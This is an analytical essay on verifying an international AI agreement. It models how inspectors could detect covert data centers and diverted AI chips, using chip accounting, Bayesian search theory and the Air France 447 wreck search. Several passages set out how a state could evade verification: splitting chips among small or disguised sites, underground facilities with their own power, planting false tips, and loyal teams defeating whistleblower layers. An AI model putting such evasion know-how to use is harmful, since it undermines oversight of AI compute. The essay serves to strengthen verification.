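The central estimate, according to a passage that a reader quoted in an online discussion, is that China could acquire between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing capacity without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. The range is meant to have an 80% chance of containing the true value. The estimate assumes that China begins diverting chips a year before the deal, and that both China's diversion and the US effort to prevent it are competent. In one branch of the scenario, the world has about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029, so the range would be 200,000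 to 2.8 million H100-equivalents.

Participants in the discussion put the median number of chips a project could start with at 1.5 million H100-equivalents. This estimate doesn't allow for detection, so the chance that someone discovers the project later has to be judged separately. The branch about a covert project assumes a smaller stock of about 500,000. The group considers it very likely that somebody would detect a project of that size by 2040, and even more likely if lie detectors and methods for checking AI use without exposing private data improve. It acknowledges that its members had different intuitions about covert projects.

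One estimate in the scenario includes later detection. As another reader quotes it, the AI Futures Project gives a covert project less than a 10% chance of both staying undetected and progressing fast enough to win. This doesn't determine λ. If an undetected project had a 50% chance of progressing fast enough, its chance of staying hidden would have to be below 20%, so λ would have to average more than 0.16 per year over ten years. If the chance of progressing fast enough were only 5%, even a λ of zero would be consistent with the estimate.

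The same reader doubts that such low odds would deter China, because the agreement would slow American progress whether or not the covert project succeeded. That objection is about China's incentive to cheat, so even a reliable estimate of λ would not resolve it.

### Counting chips

Chip accounting gives an upper limit on the size of a hidden project without any search, by subtracting the chips with known owners from all chips produced. Koopmanschap and Barten's count leaves 4.5 million chips (20.2 million − 15.7 million), or roughly a million after further tracing. If hidden chips can come only from the untraced ones, no hidden data center can hold more than that.

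This limit isn't a probability of detection, and it isn't based on search effort or a location distribution. A data center with 100,000 H100-equivalents could be well below it and never be noticed. By the 2024 rule of 1 kilowatt each, a million H100-equivalents would draw about a gigawatt, which would be hard to conceal in one place. But the same chips could be split among 100 facilities of 10,000 each, and an owner who disguised the facilities might well evade a satellite search.

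The limit is also uncertain because it is a small difference between two large numbers. If the production total were 5% too low, another million chips would be unaccounted for, which would double the limit. The number of chips with known owners is uncertain too, because Epoch AI assigns chips to owners mainly from analysts' estimates, company statements and financial disclosures, and says it has no definitive breakdown of ownership. A chip therefore counts as "traced" if someone has estimated who bought it, even if nobody has seen it installed.

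A known owner can hide chips too. Suppose a company has 2 million chips in the records and moves 50,000 of them to an undeclared building. The accountant's total doesn't change, even though the agreement may prohibit such a building. Detecting the move would require inspecting the company's declared sites, and the sampling methods used for nuclear inventories work well for that.

The million chips that are untraced today are about 5% of all the chips counted, several times the top of the AI Futures Project's range. The two figures are compatible because the 5% is an upper limit under present record keeping, while the project's range is an estimate of what a determined government could divert if the United States were actively trying to stop it.

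### How a tip changes the search

A tip often doesn't identify the exact site. Someone may know that a project exists in a certain province but not which building it occupies. Such a tip changes the location distribution, and searchers can then use satellites and inspections as before.

Suppose one hidden data center is equally likely to be at any of 1,000 candidate sites, 50 of which are in the north. The probability that it is in the north is 0.05. Then an informant says that it is there. Suppose an informant would say this with probability 0.6 if it were true and 0.05 if the data center were elsewhere. By Bayes' rule, the new probability for the north is

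(0.05 × 0.6) / (0.05 × 0.6 + 0.95 × 0.05) = 0.39.

Each northern site now has a probability of 0.0077, 12 times that of any other site. If a visit to the right site succeeds with probability 0.9, visiting all 50 northern sites gives a detection probability P of 0.35. Before the tip, the same 50 visits would have given 0.045.

If the visits find nothing, the probability for the north falls to 0.06, close to where it started. The inspectors should then go back to the rest of the list, since the informant was probably wrong. An inspector who took the tip as certain would keep returning to the same 50 buildings.

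A tip about location can let satellite analysts buy sharp images of 50 sites instead of 1,000, much as a news report led Epoch AI's team to the right county in Mississippi. A tip about the building itself, such as a photograph of the interior, can also raise the recognition probability, which can help when the building looks like a warehouse in every overhead image.

Informants are less useful if nobody can follow up their tips. The IAEA does follow up tips about suspect sites, and Baker notes that it does so much more often in countries that have accepted an Additional Protocol, which lowers the political barrier to such inspections.

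Planners can also calculate how extra follow-up effort changes the detection rate. If tips arrive at a rate ν and searchers confirm a fraction f of them, then λ = νf. Suppose tips like the one about the north arrive about once every two years. With 50 visits after each tip, f is 0.35 and λ is about 0.17 per year. With 25 visits, both are half as large. A planner can therefore use the allocation theorem to divide the visits, even without knowing how to increase ν.

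An owner can interfere by planting false tips. If informants were as likely to name the north when the data center was elsewhere as when it was there, a tip about the north would leave the probability of its being there at 0.05. If the owner made false tips more common than true ones, a tip about the north would give a searcher reason to look elsewhere, but only if the searcher knew about the deception.

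## Unequal concealment and what an empty search shows

Satellites, inspectors and informants all find some hidden data centers more easily than others. Using the average detection rate in the random search law gives a P that is too high, unless every facility is equally easy to find.

Suppose a hidden data center could be in an ordinary building, inside a larger industrial site, or underground. The same search has a different coverage for each type because sweep width depends on the target. In this illustration, the weights are the analyst's probabilities for each type, given that a hidden data center exists.

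| Type of site | Weight | Coverage | P | P with effort doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary building | 0.50 | 3 | 0.95 | over 0.99 |
| Inside a larger industrial site | 0.35 | 0.7 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Underground | 0.15 | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.18 |

The weighted average of the three values of P is 0.67. An analyst who averages the coverages first gets 0.5 × 3 + 0.35 × 0.7 + 0.15 × 0.1 = 1.76, and the random search law then gives a P of 0.83. If the searcher doubles the effort, the true P rises to 0.79, while the averaged coverage gives 0.97.

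### Why averaging the rate overstates P

The chance of a miss, exp(−z), falls steeply at first and then flattens. This curve never drops below any of its tangents. If m is the average coverage, the tangent at m gives

exp(−z) ≥ exp(−m) × (1 − (z − m)).

The average of z − m over the types of site is zero, so averaging both sides shows that the average of exp(−z) is at least exp(−m). The true chance of a miss is therefore at least as high as the chance calculated from the average coverage. They are equal only when every type has the same coverage. This is a case of Jensen's inequality.

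In the illustration, most of the average coverage comes from ordinary buildings. Doubling the effort raises their coverage from 3 to 6, which adds 1.5 to the average but only about five percentage points to their P. Using the averaged rate amounts to assuming that this extra coverage is spread over all three types.

A mixture also lacks the memoryless property that makes the exponential law convenient. If the site exists and the search has missed it, the probability that it is in an ordinary building drops from 0.50 to 0.07, while the probability that it is inside an industrial site rises to 0.52 and that it is underground to 0.41. Repeating the whole search would then find it with probability 0.37, so an analyst who reused the first search's P of 0.67 would overstate the chance of detection.

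### A continuous spread of concealment

Concealment may vary by degrees instead of falling into three types. A common way to model this is to multiply the coverage z by a random factor for each facility. The factor has an average of 1 and follows a gamma distribution, a family of skewed curves for positive quantities. Its shape parameter, ν, sets the spread, and the standard deviation is 1/√ν. Averaging exp(−z × factor) over this distribution gives (1 + z/ν)^(−ν), so

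P = 1 − (1 + z/ν)^(−ν).

At z = 3 and ν = 1, P is 0.75, compared with 0.95 under the ordinary law.

| Spread of the factor | P at z = 1 | P at z = 3 | P at z = 10 | Coverage needed for P = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (random search law) | 0.63 | 0.95 | over 0.99 | 3 |
| ν = 5 | 0.60 | 0.90 | over 0.99 | 4.1 |
| ν = 1 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.91 | 19 |
| ν = 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.47 | 0.60 | about 40,000 |

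The spread matters much more in a long search than in a short one. With ν = 1, raising P from 0.75 to 0.95 takes 16 more units of coverage, because most of the facilities still hidden by then are hard to find. P still approaches 1 for any ν as coverage grows, since every facility in this model has some chance of detection. Nobody has measured ν for hidden data centers.

### When the sweep width is unknown

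Search theorists first used this mathematics to handle uncertainty about the sensor. Most results on optimal search, including those in *The true detection probability versus the subjective detection probability*, assume that the detection function is known from physics or repeated tests. Richardson and Belkin (1972), in *Optimal Search with Uncertain Sweep Width*, dropped this assumption. They considered a stationary target and a fixed but unknown sweep width, and described the searcher's beliefs about the sweep width with a gamma distribution. They derived the optimal search plan, the probability of detection as a function of time, and how an unsuccessful search changes the searcher's beliefs about the target's location and the sweep width. Stone's *Theory of Optimal Search* also covers uncertain sweep width.

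The rule of equal marginal returns still works if the planner averages the detection function over the possible sweep widths rather than putting the average sweep width into the exponential formula. Suppose two regions are the same size and the target is k times as likely to be in one as in the other. If the sweep width is known, the searcher should start on the less likely region once coverage of the likelier one reaches ln k. If it is uncertain with ν = 1, the marginal return falls as 1/(1 + z)², and that threshold becomes √k − 1.

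When k is 2, these values are 0.69 and 0.41, so uncertainty about the sensor makes the searcher move on sooner. When k is 100, they are 4.6 and 9, so the uncertainty makes the searcher stay longer. Early in the search, the sensor may be good enough that it would probably have already found a target in the likelier region. After a long search without success, the searcher begins to suspect that the sensor is poor, so the target could still be there.

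Greater uncertainty speeds up the best plan's outward spread from the most likely location early in a search, and slows it only after the search has gone on unsuccessfully for some time. Belkin's follow-up note, *On the Rate of Expansion of Gamma Search Plans* (1975), corrected Richardson and Belkin's earlier claim that greater uncertainty always slows the spread.

The gamma distribution can describe either variation among facilities or ignorance about the sensor. Both interpretations give the same P for a single hidden facility, but they give different results for two. At z = 3 and ν = 1, the search misses any one facility with probability 0.25. If the two differ independently in how well they are hidden, it misses both with probability 0.06. If they are equally well hidden and the searcher doesn't know how good the sensor is, the probability of missing both is 1/(1 + 6) = 0.14, because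 a poor sensor would miss both.

### The probability that a site exists after an empty search

Let p be the probability, before the search, that a hidden site exists. A search can come up empty because the site exists and the searcher missed it, which has probability p(1 − P), or because there is no site, which has probability 1 − p. These add up to 1 − pP. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a site exists after an empty search is

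p(1 − P)/(1 − pP).

The same result is simpler in terms of odds. An empty search multiplies the odds that a site exists by 1 − P. If p is 0.2, the odds before the search are 1 to 4, or 0.25. With the true P of 0.67, an empty search lowers them to about 0.084, a probability of 8%.

The formula takes p as given. The table shows what remains of several values of p after the search in the illustration.

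| p before the search | True P | Averaged rate | True P, effort doubled | Averaged rate, effort doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1.7% | 0.9% | 1.1% | 0.2% |
| 0.2 | 8% | 4% | 5% | 0.7% |
| 0.5 | 25% | 15% | 17% | 3% |
| 0.8 | 57% | 41% | 46% | 11% |

For p = 0.2, the averaged rate gives half the correct remaining probability after the first search and a seventh of it after the effort doubles. A government that starts at p = 0.8 still thinks a site is about as likely as not after the larger search, but the averaged rate would lower its estimate to 11%.

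Tatsuno and Kisi (1982), in *ILA Stopping Rules for a Search with Uncertain Sensor Capability*, studied when a searcher should give up if it is uncertain both how well the sensor works and whether the target exists. Their rule is to continue as long as the expected gain from the next moment of searching exceeds its cost. The expected gain is the value of finding the target, times the current probability that it exists, times the current average detection rate. The rule assumes that the searcher can assign a value to finding the target.

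In an invented example, p is 0.2 and finding the target is worth 1,000 times the cost of one unit of coverage. A searcher who knows the sweep width should stop at a coverage of about 5.5. With ν = 1, the searcher should continue to about 14.7, because a long unsuccessful search is then weaker evidence that there is nothing to find.

Tatsuno and Kisi reduced the uncertainty by scattering dummies in the search area before starting. Each dummy gives the same signal as the target. When the searcher finds one, they count it and put it back at a random place, so the count measures how well the sensor is working. In one of their numerical examples, the target has an even chance of existing and the searcher wants to be almost certain of finding it if it does. Using dummies cuts the average search time from 13.3 units to 4.3. When the searcher settles for an 87% chance of finding an existing target,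 dummies cut the average time by only about 5%.

Dummies also change how much an empty search lowers the probability that a site exists. Take z = 3, ν = 1 and p = 0.2 again, with ten dummies in the area. An average sensor would find dummies about 30 times, counting repeats. If the searcher makes 30 such finds but finds no site, P is 0.94 and the probability that a site exists drops to 1.4%. If the searcher makes only 5, P is 0.43 and the probability drops to 13%. An empty search without dummies would lower it to 6%. As in a sweep width trial, the dummies have to resemble the target.

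### Several sources and the ceiling on P

When sources fail independently, their chances of a miss multiply, so three sources that each have a P of 0.6 have a combined P of 1 − 0.4³ ≈ 0.94.

Now suppose that 15% of possible sites are undetectable by any source. P cannot exceed 0.85, however many sources are used or for how long. Each of the three sources can still have an overall P of 0.6, which means it finds 71% of the detectable sites. If the sources fail independently on those sites, their combined P is 0.83 instead of 0.94. For p = 0.2, even an empty search with a P of 0.85 leaves a 3.6% probability that a site exists, and more searching with the same sources cannot lower it.

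The search for Air France flight 447, which crashed in the Atlantic on 1 June 2009, shows how much these assumptions can matter. The airliner carried two recorders, each with an acoustic beacon. Searchers on two ships listened for the beacons for 31 days and heard nothing. In 2010 French accident investigators asked a team of search theorists to map where the wreck might be, taking all the earlier failed searches into account.

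*Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447* (Stone, Keller and colleagues, 2014) reports that earlier crashes suggested each beacon had a 0.8 chance of surviving. The team gave the ships a 0.9 chance of hearing a working beacon within range. If the beacons survived or failed independently, the chance of detecting a wreck in the area covered, P, was 0.92. If they always shared the same fate, perhaps because they were mounted close together, P was 0.72. The team gave shared fate three times the weight of independence, which made P 0.77. Compared with assuming independence, this raised the chance of missing a wreck in the area covered from 0.08 to 0.23, so that area kept much more of its probability on the map.

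Searchers found the wreck in April 2011, after a week of searching an area where ships had already listened thoroughly for its two beacons. Investigators recovered one beacon, which gave no signal even when they connected it to a charged battery. Before the ships began listening, the chance that both beacons were dead was 0.16 on the team's figures. If the wreck was within range, the silence raised this chance to 0.70, so listening again would probably have failed too.

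Stone and colleagues also capped P at 0.3 for the earlier surface search. Aircraft and ships had found no debris for almost six days, which seemed unlikely if the search was working as assumed, so the team allowed a 0.7 chance that it had been ineffective for some unknown reason. Like most such numbers, the 0.7 was a judgment. Welsh (2014), in *Discussion of "Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447"*, points out that a Bayesian calculation accounts only for the uncertainties that analysts choose to include. In his view, the searchers would not have found the wreck if they had treated the area already covered as clear.

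A verifier has similar reasons to expect different search methods to miss the same facilities. Koopmanschap and Barten expect satellites to miss small facilities, and they expect those same facilities to leave the fewest other traces. Epoch AI, quoted by 404 Media, expects some data centers to be so obscure that no news, rumors or existing databases mention them. Adding databases would do little to find those data centers.

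The Federation of American Scientists describes satellite images as a layer of independent information that can lend credibility to public lists of data centers. Images can provide independent evidence about a listed site, but if analysts order images only of listed sites, their search still depends on the lists, and they have no chance of finding a site that the lists leave out.

### Sources that cover each other's weak cases

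Dependence between sources can also help the searcher. An underground data center may be almost invisible from above, but building it requires an excavation crew, any of whom might talk. If one source is strong where another is weak, their combined P is higher than the product rule gives.

Suppose the searchers in the illustration add one of two sources, each with a P of 0.40 on its own. One is another kind of overhead image, which is weak on the same types of site as the original search. Its coverage is 1 for ordinary buildings, 0.24 for industrial sites and 0.03 for underground sites. The other is a network of informants among construction workers, with coverages of 0.2, 0.7 and 2 for the same three types. Within each type, the added source and the original search fail independently, so their coverages add.

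| Additional source, with a P of 0.40 on its own | Combined P | Probability of a site after an empty search (p = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| More overhead images | 0.72 | 6.5% |
| Any source, by the product rule | 0.80 | 4.8% |
| Construction informants | 0.87 | 3.0% |

Adding the informants raises P more than doubling the original search would, even though the informants alone would miss the site more than half the time. A planner who compared the sources only by their overall P would have no reason to prefer the informants to the images.

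In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker and colleagues are hopeful about combining sources. They propose six "largely independent" layers of verification, each of which could verify compliance on its own if fully implemented. Three use features built into chips or devices attached to them, and the others are whistleblower programs, interviews, and national intelligence. An owner who kept a stock of chips out of the scheme from the beginning could evade all three technical layers at once, even though the layers fail for different technical reasons. Baker and colleagues also say it is unclear how effective the personnel layers would be. Whistleblower programs depend on the number and loyalty of accomplices, and interviews depend on how well the accomplices can lie, so a small, loyal team could defeat both.

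Scher and Thiergart suggest monitoring both the electricity grid and off-grid generation, but note that a state might generate substantial power covertly. They estimate that 100,000 H100s would need about 130 MW, and reactors on some aircraft carriers produce up to the low hundreds of megawatts. An underground site with its own generator could therefore escape detection through both satellite images and grid records, but building it might give informants more to report.

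To find out whether sources cover each other's weak cases, an evaluator could try them all on the same known facilities, as in the earlier test of two surveys. Each search would have to be run without using the others' results. In the example, the original search finds about 67 of 100 facilities and the additional source finds 40. If their failures are independent, about 20 facilities should escape both. If 28 escape both, the sources share weak cases, as the two kinds of overhead images do, and if only 13 do, the sources complement each other. Chance alone would move this count by about 4 in either direction, so 100 facilities are barely enough to tell the three situations apart. The evaluator would need many more to make the comparison separately for each type of site.

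The facilities that searchers have uncovered are a poor substitute, because they again exclude those that every source missed. A standard method estimates the total by multiplying the numbers found by two sources and dividing by the number found by both. This works if the sources are independent. If there are 100 facilities and the sources are the two kinds of overhead images, they find 67 and 40, with 35 in common. The estimate is 67 × 40/35, or about 77, which leaves out most of the 28 facilities that neither source found.

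### Stating P for each type of facility

An overall P depends on the weights, which are guesses about what an owner would do. If another analyst gives underground sites a weight of 0.5 and the other two types 0.25 each, the P for the original search falls from 0.67 to 0.41. If an inspectorate reported only the 0.67, this analyst could not recalculate it with the new weights.

The values for each type don't depend on the weights, and they show which possibilities an empty search has ruled out. The results below are for p = 0.2 and the original weights.

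| Type of site | P | Probability before the search | After an empty search | After twice the effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary building | 0.95 | 10% | 0.6% | under 0.1% |
| Inside a larger industrial site | 0.50 | 7% | 4.0% | 2.0% |
| Underground | 0.10 | 3% | 3.1% | 2.9% |

The search has nearly ruled out ordinary buildings but provided almost no information about underground sites, whose probability rises slightly. Most of the remaining 8% is therefore in industrial and underground sites, so another survey of ordinary buildings would barely reduce it.

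Since smaller facilities are also harder to recognize, an inspectorate should state P separately for each combination of size and type, and give a range wherever nobody has tested the search on comparable sites. If an owner can choose freely among the types and knows how the search works, the inspectorate should plan around the lowest P, which is 0.10 in this illustration.
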